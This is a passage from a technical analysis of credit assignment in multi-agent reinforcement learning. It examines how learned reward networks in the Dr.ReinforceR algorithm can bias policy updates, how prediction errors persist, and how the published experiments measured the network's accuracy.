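| 0.2 | −0.24 | 2.56 | 5.36 | 6.55 | 29.6 |
| 0.01 | −5.68 | 0.16 | 6.00 | 0.025 | 61.5 |

As the agents turn away from A, the on-policy error falls by a factor of more than 600, while the prediction for the best outcome, AA, drops from 6 to −5.68. Anyone who watched only the training loss would conclude that the model was improving. At $p = 0.01$, AA makes up one record in 10,000, so even an error of almost 16 on it hardly affects the loss.

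The example also shows that the coverage bound can be close to the actual error. At $p = 0.01$ the worst ratio for uniform queries is $0.25/0.0001 = 2{,}500$, so the bound allows a uniform error of up to 62.7. The actual error is 61.5.

Skewed data do little harm if the agents have already settled on the best outcome. At $p = 0.99$ the prediction for AA is almost exactly 10. The large error is on BB, which the team doesn't need and for which the model predicts −9.68. Wang, Ren and colleagues found something similar for sums trained to predict returns by bootstrapping. With uniform data, the predicted values can grow without limit. With data from nearly greedy current policies, there is at least one stable set of values that yields the best policy. This guarantee is local, so it helps a team that is already close to the best policy but doesn't show that a team that starts elsewhere will get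 there.

### How the form of the model matters

The additive form pushes the prediction for AA below zero. In a sum, agent 1's switch from B to A changes the prediction by the same amount whatever agent 2 does. The prediction for AA must therefore equal the sum of the two mismatch predictions minus the prediction for BB. When the agents mostly play B, the data keep the mismatch predictions near 0 and the BB prediction near 6, so the AA prediction must be nearly −6.

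The model that only distinguishes matches from mismatches also underestimates AA, predicting 8 at $p = 0.5$, 6.24 at $p = 0.2$ and 6.00 at $p = 0.01$. However, these predictions are never below the prediction for BB. The model with the extra weight $w_{12}$ can represent the game exactly and needs only enough records of AA to learn that weight.

Before the work on Dr.ReinforceR, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) compared several forms in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small networks on one-step team games, using 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random. In their version of the Climb Game, six agents have three actions each, which makes 729 joint actions. The reward is 6 if all six choose the first action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none does. These are some of their results:

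| Form of the model | Mean squared error, all joint actions | Mean squared error, best joint action | Ranks the best joint action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output for each joint action | 0.17 | 18.45 | No |
| Sum of one term per agent | 0.58 | 52.29 | No |
| Sum of one term per pair of agents | 0.25 | 7.86 | Yes |
| Sum of one term per group of three | 0.17 | 70.77 | No |
| Average of one prediction per agent | 0.71 | 35.91 | No |

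The sum over groups of three ties for the lowest overall error, but it gives the best joint action a negative value and has the largest error on it. The simpler sum over pairs is the only form in the table that ranks that action first. So a more flexible model isn't always safer, and the overall error is a poor guide to which model to trust. For the sum of one term per agent, the formula of Wang, Ren and colleagues predicts a value of −1.21 for the best joint action. That implies a squared error of 52.0, very close to the 52.29 in the experiment.

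These errors arose under uniform sampling, so the agents' behaviour cannot have caused them. The best joint action is only one of 729, and fitting the others made the models less accurate on it. Policies that avoid it would make it even rarer in the data. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this effect in networks that predict returns. The way agents explore determines how heavily each joint action is weighted in the training loss, and the best ones get too little weight and too low a predicted value.

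### When a network averages over teammates

In the two-agent game, a private network of the kind that Colby and colleagues used learns the average reward for its own agent's action. This is $10p$ for A and $6(1-p)$ for B, where $p$ is the probability that the teammate plays A. At $p = 0.5$ these are 5 and 3, so A looks better. At $p = 0.2$ they are 2 and 4.8, and at $p = 0.01$ they are 0.1 and 5.94. B looks better whenever $p$ is below 3/8, although the best outcome requires both agents to play A.

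This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. Palmer (2019), in *Independent Learning Approaches*, describes it as agents drifting towards a robust but inferior joint policy, because the inferior actions pay more on average across the teammate's choices. In the two-agent game it needs a teammate who already leans towards B, but in other games a teammate who acts at random is enough. Palmer gives an example with three actions, shown here with the average for each row added:

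| Agent's action | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B | Teammate plays C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 5 | −4.7 |
| B | −30 | 5 | 6 | −6.3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

An agent that judges each action by its average reward chooses C, and the team gets 7 instead of 11. An agent that judges each action by the highest reward it has brought would choose A, but chance rewards can mislead it. In a second version of the game, CC gives a reward of 14 half of the time and 0 otherwise. An agent that goes by the highest reward would now choose C, although CC is still worth only 7 on average.

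Relative overgeneralisation differs from the additive model's mistake about AA because the private network's values are correct for what it was trained to predict. Playing A really does bring only 2 on average when the teammate plays A 20% of the time, whereas the additive model's value of −0.24 for AA is wrong. The two are related because the additive model predicts the same gain from switching to A, $10p - 6(1-p)$, whatever the teammate does, and this gain equals the difference between the private network's two values. At $p = 0.2$ it predicts a loss of 2.8 from switching to A even when the teammate is certain to play A, where the true gain is 10.

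Agents can also settle on a worse outcome without a learned reward function. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, analyse a game with the same structure and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If each agent plays the better action with a probability below 1/3, the exact policy gradient pushes both agents towards the worse outcome. This happens because each agent adjusts only its own policy while averaging over the other's current behaviour. A single learner that chose both actions together could move straight to the better outcome. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a small gridworld with exactly computed values. The agents settled on a position where a teammate's slip does little harm, rather than the best position, where a slip brings a penalty of 10.

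Ending up at BB therefore doesn't prove that a team's reward network is faulty, since perfect predictions might have led the team there too. A central network such as Dr.ReinforceR's can at least store a reward of 10 for AA and 6 for BB, whatever the agents do. But if each agent plays A only 1% of the time, the network has to learn the reward for AA from one record in 10,000.

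## How prediction errors reach the policies and persist

Castellini and colleagues make two claims about wrong reward networks that are hard to reconcile. In discussing their experiments, they worry that skewed data spoil the predictions, which worsens the policies' learning signal and leaves the policies stuck in a suboptimal region. In their theory, they argue that even wrong predictions leave the average policy update unchanged. If the theory holds, errors can make learning slower and noisier, but they can't push the agents in a wrong direction.

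The argument is correct for errors about the current step, where a wrong prediction for an action that an agent might have taken only adds noise. It fails for errors about later steps, because a wrong prediction about the situations that an action leads to can change which action the agent learns to take.

### Lemma 1 and Corollary 1

With the true reward function, the algorithm subtracts the following total from agent $i$'s return:

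$$B^i_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s_{t+l})\, R(s_{t+l}, \langle a^{-i}_{t+l}, c^i \rangle).$$

The difference return is $G_t - B^i_t$. Lemma 1 states that $B^i_t$ is an unbiased baseline, which means subtracting it does not change the average update. Corollary 1 extends this to the total computed with $R_\psi$, on the grounds that the derivation uses no property of the reward function. A convergence theorem then states that if the average update is the same as with the shared reward, the agents reach a local optimum under the same conditions as ordinary policy gradient methods.

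All three results rely on the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action it is used to evaluate, a rule *SeeUPO* (2026) restates as a lemma. The first term of $B^i_t$ ($l = 0$) satisfies this rule because its value is the same whatever agent $i$ does.

In the three-robot example, an error in this term averages out. Robot 3 got a credit of 0.25 for collecting when robots 1 and 2 also collected, although it contributed nothing. If it had waited, the team would still have earned 1 and the algorithm would have subtracted the same 0.75, so waiting would also have brought a credit of 0.25. Robot 3 collects half of the time, so its parameter moves up or down by 0.125 step sizes with equal probability. The faulty network is therefore worse here than exact credit, which would not move the parameter at all, but better than the shared reward, which would move it by 0.5 step sizes.

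### The step that fails

The terms with $l \ge 1$ use later states. The environment draws $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and $a_t$ includes agent $i$'s own action. For example, if a robot can step left or right, the two steps lead to different positions, so the algorithm subtracts different amounts. These terms therefore depend on agent $i$'s action, although they are supposed to be independent of it.

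In the 2020 preprint, the proof writes the whole baseline as one quantity and moves it out of the sum over agent $i$'s actions, as if it were the same for each of them. The journal version spells out the future, which makes the problem easier to find. For a given state and given teammates' actions, the contribution of the baseline contains

$$\sum_{a^i_t} \nabla \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t) \sum_{\text{futures}} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \cdots B^i_t.$$

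The next line moves the gradient in front of the sum over $a^i_t$, as in the usual proof that a baseline term has zero expectation. This step is valid only if the inner sum has the same value for every $a^i_t$. But the factor $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ generally differs between actions, so the inner sum does too.

Elsewhere in the journal version, Castellini and colleagues concede a dependence of this kind, but only for agents that can't see the full state. Such an agent chooses its actions from its local history, the record of its own observations and actions. Its later histories contain the current action, so they conclude that the gradient can't be moved outside the sum, that the baseline is biased in general and that the convergence guarantee is lost. This reasoning is sound, but it also applies under full observability, because later states depend on the current action in the same way.

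### What the average update follows

It is possible to work out what the agents learn instead. Hold $s_t$ and $a_t$ fixed and average over everything that happens afterwards, with a network that stays the same while the algorithm scores the episode. In each later state, agent $i$ draws its action from $\pi^i$ independently of its teammates. Averaging the predictions over $\pi^i$ therefore gives the same result, on average, as the prediction for the joint action that the team actually plays there:

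$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s_{t+l})\, R_\psi(s_{t+l}, \langle a^{-i}_{t+l}, c^i \rangle) \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\psi(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

Write $b^i_t$ for the term that the algorithm subtracts for the current step. The average difference return is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{G}^i_t \mid s_t, a_t\big] = R(s_t, a_t) - b^i_t + \sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) - R_\psi(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

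The term $b^i_t$ is a valid baseline, so it drops out of the average update, leaving the immediate reward plus the discounted later residuals.

If the network predicts 0 everywhere, each residual equals the reward and the update is ordinary REINFORCE. If the network is perfect, every later residual is 0 and only the immediate reward remains in the update. This second case always applies to Dr.Reinforce, the variant with a known reward formula. It teaches each agent to choose the action with the highest immediate reward in the states the team visits, regardless of where that action leads.

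A two-step episode is enough to check this. An agent chooses between L and R on the first step. L gives a reward of 1 now and 0 later, while R gives 0 now and 10 later, whatever the agent does on the second step. With no discounting, R is better by 9. Suppose the network predicts every reward correctly except perhaps the later reward after R.

| Predicted later reward after R | What the update credits to L | What the update credits to R | R's lead over L |
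|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 (correct) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | 1 | −5 | −6 |

The credits leave out the first step's baseline, which is the same for both actions. If the agent picks each action half the time, the log-odds of R change on average by a quarter of the lead times the step size. They rise by 2.25 step sizes in the first row and fall by 0.25 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The agent learns to take R only if the prediction is below 9, so it learns the right choice from a completely untrained network and the wrong one from a perfect network.

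This changes which errors matter. Averaged over all steps, the subtracted term is still as accurate as the network is on the agents' own play, as the previous section showed. But the update compares what follows one action with what follows another. If an agent takes R in 1% of episodes, and only R leads to certain states, those states are 100 times as common after R as they are in the data. This is the coverage ratio again, now applied to later states.

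Even a uniform error can affect the policies when episodes vary in length. A network that predicts 0.1 too little everywhere adds 0.1 to the credit for every further step, so agents that can prolong the episode have a reason to do so. If it predicts 0.1 too much, they have a reason to end the episode early. When every episode has the same number of steps, the error changes the credit for all actions equally and has no effect on average.

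### A published correction

Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, reached a matching result by starting from reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to speed up learning. They repeat one shaping step $k$ times. With $k = 0$, the return is unchanged. With $k = 1$, the agent's return loses only the current step's average reward. As $k$ goes to infinity, it loses the average reward of every step, which gives the difference return. They name the 2020 preprint as a method that uses the difference return.

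The policy gradient is unchanged for $k = 1$ and generally biased for $k \ge 2$. In Li, Xie and Lu's formula for the shaped value of an action, the later rewards that shaping subtracts are averages given the current state and joint action. As $k$ grows, only the immediate reward minus a harmless baseline remains, as in the derivation above for a perfect network. Li, Xie and Lu don't discuss Lemma 1. The journal version of the Dr.Reinforce paper, accepted in October 2022 after their work had appeared, still contains the lemma and its corollary.

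They are wrong to say that the difference return corresponds to COMA's counterfactual advantage. COMA's baseline depends only on the current state and the teammates' current actions, because the critic's predictions already include everything that would follow from each alternative action. Foerster and colleagues' proof that the baseline doesn't change the average update therefore holds. The difference return, however, averages over the agent's action again in each later state, which the agent's actual action has helped to determine.

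How much harm the bias does is less clear. Li, Xie and Lu prove a bound on how far a single learning agent, with its teammates held fixed, can end up below the best policy, and the bound gets looser as $k$ increases. For rewards between 0 and 1, it allows an extra shortfall of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ at $k = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 198, but no return can exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible shortfall. They caution that this doesn't imply a poor policy. They also describe a case with no bias, in which actions don't affect the next state, so later rewards are the same on average whatever the agent does now.

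Their experiments include such a case. In a game with 16 agents, 16 actions and 16 steps, the reward on each step depends on one agent's action, and the only thing the agents observe is the number of the step. The authors trained a reward network and used a parameter $\beta$ to control how much of its output the algorithm subtracts. The return becomes

$$\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l \Big(r_{t+l} - \beta^{l+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{c^i \sim \pi^i}\big[R_\psi(s_{t+l}, \langle a^{-i}_{t+l}, c^i\rangle)\big]\Big),$$

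which is the ordinary return at $\beta = 0$ and the difference return at $\beta = 1$. In the 16-step game, learning improved as $\beta$ increased. In three tasks where agents move into position around landmarks, $\beta = 1$ generally learned faster than $\beta = 0$ at first but usually finished below $\beta = 0.95$, and sometimes below $\beta = 0$. On nine StarCraft combat maps it was unstable and did badly throughout. A value of 0.6 worked best on the hard maps and 0.3 on the hardest.

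The derivation predicts the contrast between the 16-step game and the landmark tasks, because actions affect later states only in the landmark tasks. The StarCraft results are harder to interpret. Li, Xie and Lu attribute them mostly to errors in the reward network, which has to cover a much larger space in StarCraft. They ran each setting five times.

The experiments also understate how short-sighted Dr.ReinforceR is. They use MAPPO, a policy gradient method that learns a separate network to predict the ordinary return from each state, and this network restores part of the later rewards. With the experiments' settings and an exact network, a reward ten steps ahead would keep about 40% of its weight at $\beta = 1$, whereas in Dr.ReinforceR with a perfect reward network it would keep none. Castellini and colleagues suspect that their algorithm is short-sighted in this way on the one StarCraft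 map where COMA clearly beats it.

### Default actions and the proposed repairs

A difference reward with a fixed default action behaves differently, because its later terms don't cancel even with a perfect network. On average, the update then follows

$$R(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_{t+l}, a_{t+l}) - R(s_{t+l}, \langle a^{-i}_{t+l}, c^i \rangle) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

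When the agent looks ahead, it counts only its own later difference rewards. Suppose that R opens a door to an item worth 10, and that the default action is to wait. If the agent itself must pick up the item on the second step, its later difference reward is 10 and R keeps its lead of 9. If a teammate picks up the item, replacing the agent's second action with waiting changes nothing, so its later difference reward is 0 and L leads by 1. The agent then gets no credit for opening the door, although the team needs it open to get the item.

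With a learned network, every later term also includes a prediction for the default action at full weight, and this prediction may be inaccurate if agents rarely take that action. Using a default action therefore avoids a systematic loss of later rewards but increases exposure to the network's worst predictions.

In the journal version, Castellini and colleagues propose, but do not test, three ways to restore the guarantee under partial observability. Two fail for the same reason as Lemma 1.

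The first is to compute the average over a fixed policy $\mu$ instead of the agent's current one. This removes the agent's later histories from the baseline but leaves the later states and the teammates' later actions. In the L-and-R example, the reward of 10 arrives whatever the agent does on the second step, so the average over any policy is 10. The algorithm subtracts all of it, and L again ranks above R. In other tasks the later terms may cancel only partly, as they may with a default action, which is a $\mu$ that always picks the same action.

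The second is to keep the agent's current policy but base all its later probabilities on the history up to step $t$. The current action no longer affects these probabilities, but it still affects the rewards they multiply, because the algorithm evaluates those rewards in the later states. The result in the example is the same as before.

The third proposal works. It adds to each reward the term $\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$, where the potential $\phi$ is some function of the state. Over the rest of an episode that ends in state $s_T$, nearly everything cancels:

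$$\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^l \big(\gamma\phi(s_{t+l+1}) - \phi(s_{t+l})\big) = \gamma^{T-t}\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_t).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\phi(s_t)$ remains, and the current action can't affect it. For example, if the potential is the predicted reward of the second step, and that prediction is wrongly 15 after R, then R receives an extra 15 on the first step and loses 15 on the second. Its total is still 10 and its lead over L is still 9, as they would be for any other prediction.

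Li, Xie and Lu prove the corresponding result for a potential that also depends on the teammates' actions, namely the average reward over the agent's own policy. After the cancellation, the return of every agent is simply

$$G_t - \sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s_t)\, R_\psi(s_t, \langle a^{-i}_t, c^i \rangle).$$

The algorithm subtracts one prediction, for the current step, from the ordinary return. Corollary 1 holds for this version, which needs no change to the reward network. However, the agent's signal is noisier because it again includes the effects of everything its teammates do later in the episode, which difference rewards were meant to remove. Values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 are a compromise. With $\beta = 0.95$ and a perfect network, a reward one step ahead keeps 10% of its weight in the return, and a reward 20 steps ahead keeps 66%.

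### Which errors last

The network, treated as fixed so far, keeps learning from the agents' behaviour during training. Whether an error persists depends on whether it attracts the agents or drives them away.

Suppose that two actions, A and B, give the same immediate reward and each leads to a later reward of 10. The network predicts 8 after A and 12 after B. The later residuals are 2 and −2, so Dr.ReinforceR favours A by 4. As the agent takes A more often, new data raise the prediction after A towards 10, which removes 2 of A's advantage. The agent takes B less and less, so the prediction of 12 hardly changes, and a gap of 2 remains in A's favour. The result would be the same if the later reward after B were 20 and the prediction 22, and the agent would then avoid the better action because the prediction for it is slightly too high.

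In this algorithm, agents avoid places where reward is overpredicted, so those errors go uncorrected. They move toward places where it is underpredicted, and the rewards they observe there correct the prediction. If the prediction itself is the reward, agents instead move toward overpredictions, which get corrected, and avoid underpredictions, which persist. For example, an agent that trains on predictions of 8 after A and 12 after B moves to B, where observing true rewards would bring the 12 down to 10. The 8 would stay, because the agent no longer goes to A. COMA fits this second case because its average update follows the critic's prediction for the action taken.

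| Use of the prediction | Prediction too high | Prediction too low |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted for later steps (Dr.ReinforceR) | Agents stay away and the error lasts | Agents come and new data correct it |
| Used as the reward, or as the value of the action taken (COMA) | Agents come and new data correct it | Agents stay away and the error lasts |

The corrections in the table require new data with true rewards. A reward model trained on human preferences may get no new judgements once the agents begin to exploit it, in which case overprediction can also persist.

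How long a prediction error lasts depends on how often the agents take the action it affects. If each use of the action removes 10% of the remaining error, about seven uses halve it. An agent that takes the action in half of its episodes needs about 13 episodes to halve the error, and one that takes it in 1% of them needs about 660. In practice, the effect is weaker because data from other states may correct the error through the shared parameters (or make it worse), and because random starting positions put agents in many states that their policies would rarely reach.

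### The race between the network and the policies

An overprediction does lasting harm only if the agents turn away before the network corrects it. This is one reason Castellini and colleagues warn that the reward network must converge before the policies get stuck.

A small model shows how much the speeds matter. Suppose that A pays 1 at once, B pays nothing, and neither brings any later reward. The network is right about B but overpredicts the reward on the step after A by $e$, which is 5 at the start. A's lead over B in the update is $1 - e$, so the agent moves away from A until the error falls below 1. Let $p$ be the probability of A and $\theta$ its log-odds, starting from $p = 0.5$. Let $\alpha$ be the policy's step size and $\kappa$ the fraction of the error that the network removes at each visit. Treating the average changes per episode as smooth gives

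$$\frac{d\theta}{dn} = \alpha\, p(1-p)(1-e), \qquad \frac{de}{dn} = -\kappa\, p\, e,$$

where $n$ counts episodes. Both rates contain $p$. As A becomes rare, the network gets fewer chances to correct its error, and the policy gets fewer chances to change its mind.

The table shows A's lowest probability at each of three network speeds, with $\alpha = 0.01$. The last column shows results from the same model for the earlier choice between L and R, where the prediction after R starts at 0 and rises towards the correct value of 10.

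| Share of the error removed per visit ($\kappa$) | A's lowest probability | R's highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | about $10^{-10}$ | 0.98 |

With the fastest network, the agent barely moves away from A before the error shrinks and A recovers. With the slowest, A's probability would take impossibly long to reach its lowest point, let alone recover. After roughly 30,000 episodes, the agent has tried A only about 220 times, the overprediction has fallen from 5 to 4, and A's probability is about 0.1%. The network could easily represent the correct prediction, but the agent now tries A too rarely to supply the data needed to learn it.

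The opposite advice applies to the choice between L and R. A slow network lets the agent learn to take R, the better action, because the unpredicted reward still counts in R's favour. Once the prediction passes 9, the update favours L, and R's probability starts to fall. From its peak, that probability takes at least 120 further episodes to drop to one half with the fastest network, 930 with the middle one and 7,200 with the slowest, and then it keeps falling. Whether the agent ends up with R therefore depends partly on when training stops. A network that learns faster than the agent gives it less noisy credit for immediate rewards but removes its incentive to pursue later ones.

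This may help explain why the grid search by Castellini and colleagues selected a learning rate for the reward network that was below the policy's in predator–prey but far above it in the multi-rover task. A predator far from its prey earns nothing until it or a teammate gets close, and a slow network would preserve some of that later reward. As before, though, the rates alone are weak evidence.

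Updating the policies more slowly, as the convergence proof for COMA requires, thus gives the network time to correct overpredictions, but it can't remove the bias in the difference return. In the sense illustrated by the L-and-R example, where later rewards are lost completely, that bias is greatest when the network has nothing left to correct.

### Bad outcomes without bad predictions

As the previous section noted, a team can also settle on a poor joint action when its predictions are perfect. In the two-agent game with payoffs of 10 for AA, 6 for BB and 0 for a mismatch, suppose that both agents play A with probability $p$. The average update to each agent's log-odds of A is then proportional to

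$$p(1-p)\big(10p - 6(1-p)\big) = p(1-p)(16p - 6).$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.375, so exact rewards also push the team towards BB from there. The formula holds for any network, whether perfect or untrained, because the game has a single step and the current-step baseline doesn't affect the average.

It holds even for the additive model that predicted −0.24 for AA at $p = 0.2$. That prediction is more than 10 too low, but the algorithm uses it only as part of an average over the agent's own policy. If the teammate plays A, the model's average is $0.2 \times (-0.24) + 0.8 \times 2.56 = 2$, and the true average is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2$. If the teammate plays B, both averages are 4.8. With two agents and a model fitted to their current policies, the errors cancel exactly, so every update is the same as with a perfect network. In larger teams, the errors don't generally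 cancel exactly, and such a model can add noise.

BB is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Li, Xie and Lu note that in a team with a shared reward, the best joint policy is one such equilibrium and the others are suboptimal. They use "policy-invariant" to mean that a method's gradient is unbiased, but an unbiased gradient can still lead to a suboptimal equilibrium.

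Telling the causes apart takes more than one comparison. If a team does worse with Dr.ReinforceR than with Dr.Reinforce, prediction errors are a likely reason. If it does equally well with both, the network may be accurate enough, but both methods could still be neglecting later rewards, because they subtract the same later terms. Only a comparison with an unbiased method, such as REINFORCE with the shared reward or with the current-step baseline, can reveal this problem. If the unbiased method also ends at BB, the difficulty is coordination.

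### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a similar problem in economics. In such an equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about their opponents, and those beliefs are correct for the situations that arise in play. Their beliefs about other situations can be false, and repeating the game doesn't correct them because the players never observe anything that contradicts them.

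The parallel is closest when the network's output is the reward. In a modified version of the two-agent game, an agent who switches from BB to A alone brings the team a reward of 8 instead of 0, but the network still predicts 0. Agents that train on the predictions stay at BB, because every reward they observe there is 6, as predicted, and they have no reason to try the switch that would give a higher reward. BB is therefore self-confirming even though it is not a Nash equilibrium of the true modified game. In the original game, BB is already a Nash equilibrium, so no false prediction for AA is needed to explain why agents stay there.

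Dr.ReinforceR would escape this trap, because an agent that occasionally plays A observes the true reward of 8, and the update compares that reward with 6 regardless of what the network predicted. It gets trapped instead in later states where an overprediction makes a good action look bad.

Even in game theory, it is hard to establish when self-confirming play must produce a Nash outcome. Fudenberg and Levine had stated a theorem that a self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome if beliefs meet a consistency condition and some others. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved it with a counterexample. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call the false beliefs that can persist in such equilibria "superstitions". They trace to these beliefs the problem described by the Lucas critique, that relationships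 estimated under one economic policy may fail under another. A reward network fitted to one set of agents' policies may likewise fail when used to predict rewards under another set.

An agent's initial beliefs can also determine the outcome of learning. In *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, Wellman and Hu simulated trading agents and gave one of them a model of how the others respond. The system reliably reached a state in which every agent's expectations came true, but which state it reached depended strongly on the learner's initial beliefs. With some initial beliefs, the learner ended up worse off than if it had not tried to model the others.

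Self-confirming equilibrium is only a partial analogy for Dr.ReinforceR. A player in such an equilibrium goes wrong because some belief is false, so correcting all beliefs would remove the problem. But an agent trained on the difference return can choose L over R even when the reward network is correct everywhere.

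## What the Dr.ReinforceR experiments measured

Castellini and colleagues published their grid experiments twice, with different results for the reward network. In the 2020 preprint, the network's errors on situations outside the agents' own play grew with team size in one task, and Castellini and colleagues suggested that this was why the agents did worse there. In the journal version, published online in 2022 with added experiments on StarCraft combat, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues found that the errors were small and that using the network reduced performance little or not at all. Both versions include a warning that the agents' behaviour can bias the network.

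### The tasks and the returns

Both tasks use a 10 × 10 grid and teams of three, five or eight agents. The multi-rover task has as many landmarks as agents, and its reward is dense because it depends on the distances to the landmarks at every step. In the predator–prey task, a team far from its prey receives no reward, so the reward is sparse.

The main comparisons are with these methods:

- Dr.Reinforce, which uses the exact reward formula. Castellini and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for Dr.ReinforceR.
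- REINFORCE with the shared reward.
- COMA.
- A method with a central critic but no separate credit for each agent.
- A policy gradient version of Colby and colleagues' method, with a private network for each agent.

Dr.Reinforce isn't a strict upper bound, since an imperfect network can preserve some of the later rewards that exact difference returns remove. The journal version also compares against an exact planner, but only for three agents, because larger teams have too many joint actions for exact planning to be practical.

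The papers present the returns as training curves and give no table of final values. In the short conference version, the plots by Castellini and colleagues run from −400 to −50 for three rovers and from −600 to −200 for eight. For predator–prey they run from 0 to 600 with three predators and from 0 to 1,600 with eight. The two full accounts describe the curves as follows:

| Task | Preprint | Journal version |
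|---|---|---|
| Multi-rover, three agents | Dr.ReinforceR matches Dr.Reinforce, and COMA also learns good policies | Both versions are far ahead of the other methods |
| Multi-rover, larger teams | Dr.ReinforceR falls behind Dr.Reinforce but still beats the other methods | Dr.ReinforceR generally matches Dr.Reinforce, and their lead over the others shrinks |
| Predator–prey | Dr.ReinforceR equals or nearly equals Dr.Reinforce, and the others struggle in larger teams | Dr.ReinforceR equals or nearly equals Dr.Reinforce, REINFORCE and Colby's method come close, and COMA does very badly |

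The important difference is in the second row. In the preprint, exact rewards keep working as the multi-rover team grows and learned ones don't, so the network is the likely cause. The conference version suggests that the network overfits to the rewards it trained on, and on a 2021 poster Castellini and colleagues note that it may sometimes fail to generalise. In the journal version, the method with exact rewards seems to struggle in larger teams too, which errors in the network's predictions can't explain. Castellini and colleagues suggest there that difference rewards send every agent towards the landmark farthest from the team, which improves the reward for that landmark but leaves others uncovered.

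The predator–prey results are weaker evidence about the network than they look. If the network always predicted 0, Dr.ReinforceR would be ordinary REINFORCE, which does almost as well as Dr.Reinforce in the journal version. The team would therefore have done almost as well even if the network had learned nothing.

The task may also be unusually easy for a reward network. The papers describe a single team bonus when the prey is in range, which would give three and eight predators the same maximum return in episodes of equal length. But the tops of the two plots, 600 and 1,600, are exactly proportional to team size. This suggests that each predator near the prey earns a separate bonus, although longer episodes for larger teams would have the same effect. The journal version also says that each agent contributes independently to the common goal. If the reward is a sum of separate bonuses, the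 network can learn the reward for each predator's moves regardless of what its teammates do, so having few examples of particular joint actions does little harm.

Dr.Reinforce's success in predator–prey is somewhat surprising, because with exact rewards the average update credits an agent only with its immediate reward. A predator four cells from the prey therefore gets no credit for moving closer. Perhaps a predator that has learned to step towards a prey two cells away does the same from farther off, since its policy receives relative positions as input. Neither version of the paper tests this.

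### The error test

Castellini and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the true rewards on two sets of state-action pairs. For the on-policy set, they recorded the trained agents as they played. For the off-policy set, they drew states and joint actions uniformly from all possible pairs. They divided the prediction errors by the difference between the highest and lowest reward to compare them across tasks and team sizes.

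The Dr.ReinforceR experiments tested COMA's critic in the same way. The true returns were unknown, so each one was estimated from 100 simulated continuations under the learned policies.

In the preprint, the reward network's errors stay low on both sets in predator–prey, but in multi-rover the mean and spread of its off-policy errors increase with team size. Castellini and colleagues conclude that the network predicts some pairs well but doesn't generalise across the whole reward function, and that this may be why larger teams do worse. In the journal version, they report low errors with little spread on both sets in both tasks, and give this as a reason why Dr.ReinforceR generally matches Dr.Reinforce. COMA's critic has larger errors in both versions, especially in multi-rover, where some exceed the whole range of returns.

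There are several reasons not to read too much into the uniform errors, whether high or low. The clearest is that COMA's critic has a very low off-policy error with larger teams in predator–prey, yet COMA is among the worst methods in that task. According to the journal version, most uniform samples lead to no reward under the policies that COMA learned. The critic therefore correctly predicts returns near zero, but its accuracy is limited to agents that rarely catch up with the prey.

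A similar problem affects the reward network. A randomly placed predator is within one cell of a randomly placed prey about 8% of the time. If each predator earns a separate bonus, a network that always predicts 0 has an average error of only about 0.08 of the reward range, whatever the team size. If the team earns a single bonus, the average error is about 0.22 with three predators and 0.47 with eight.

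In multi-rover, dividing errors by the reward's range can make important errors look small. Suppose the reward is minus the sum of the landmarks' distances to their nearest agents, in steps. The largest distance on the grid is 18, so with eight landmarks the range is about 144, and more with collision penalties. Moving an agent one step closer to a landmark changes that landmark's term by at most 1, which is 0.7% of the range. An error of 1% of the range is therefore larger than the effect of the step. With three landmarks, the same change is 1.9% of the range.

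The uniform set also consists mostly of pairs that the algorithm never queries. In a given state, Dr.ReinforceR queries the joint action that the team played and those that differ from it in one agent's action. With three agents, that is 13 of 125 joint actions, or about 10%. With eight, it is 33 of 390,625, or less than 0.01%. The off-policy error in the preprint could therefore grow with team size even if the predictions that the algorithm uses stay equally accurate. Those predictions may also get worse, but the test can't distinguish between the two cases.

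Even the on-policy error averages over actions, so it can hide an error that would mislead the agents. Finding such an error would require measuring the later residuals separately after each action, including the rare ones.

The preprint also suggests that in larger multi-rover teams, the policies may have settled on a poor solution before the network became accurate. Errors measured after training can't confirm or rule this out, because the policies would have settled before then.

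### What changed between the versions

The journal version doesn't explain why the multi-rover results improved. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, including these:

| Setting | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per grid experiment | 10 | 30 |
| Curves show | Mean and 90% confidence interval | Median and middle half of the runs |
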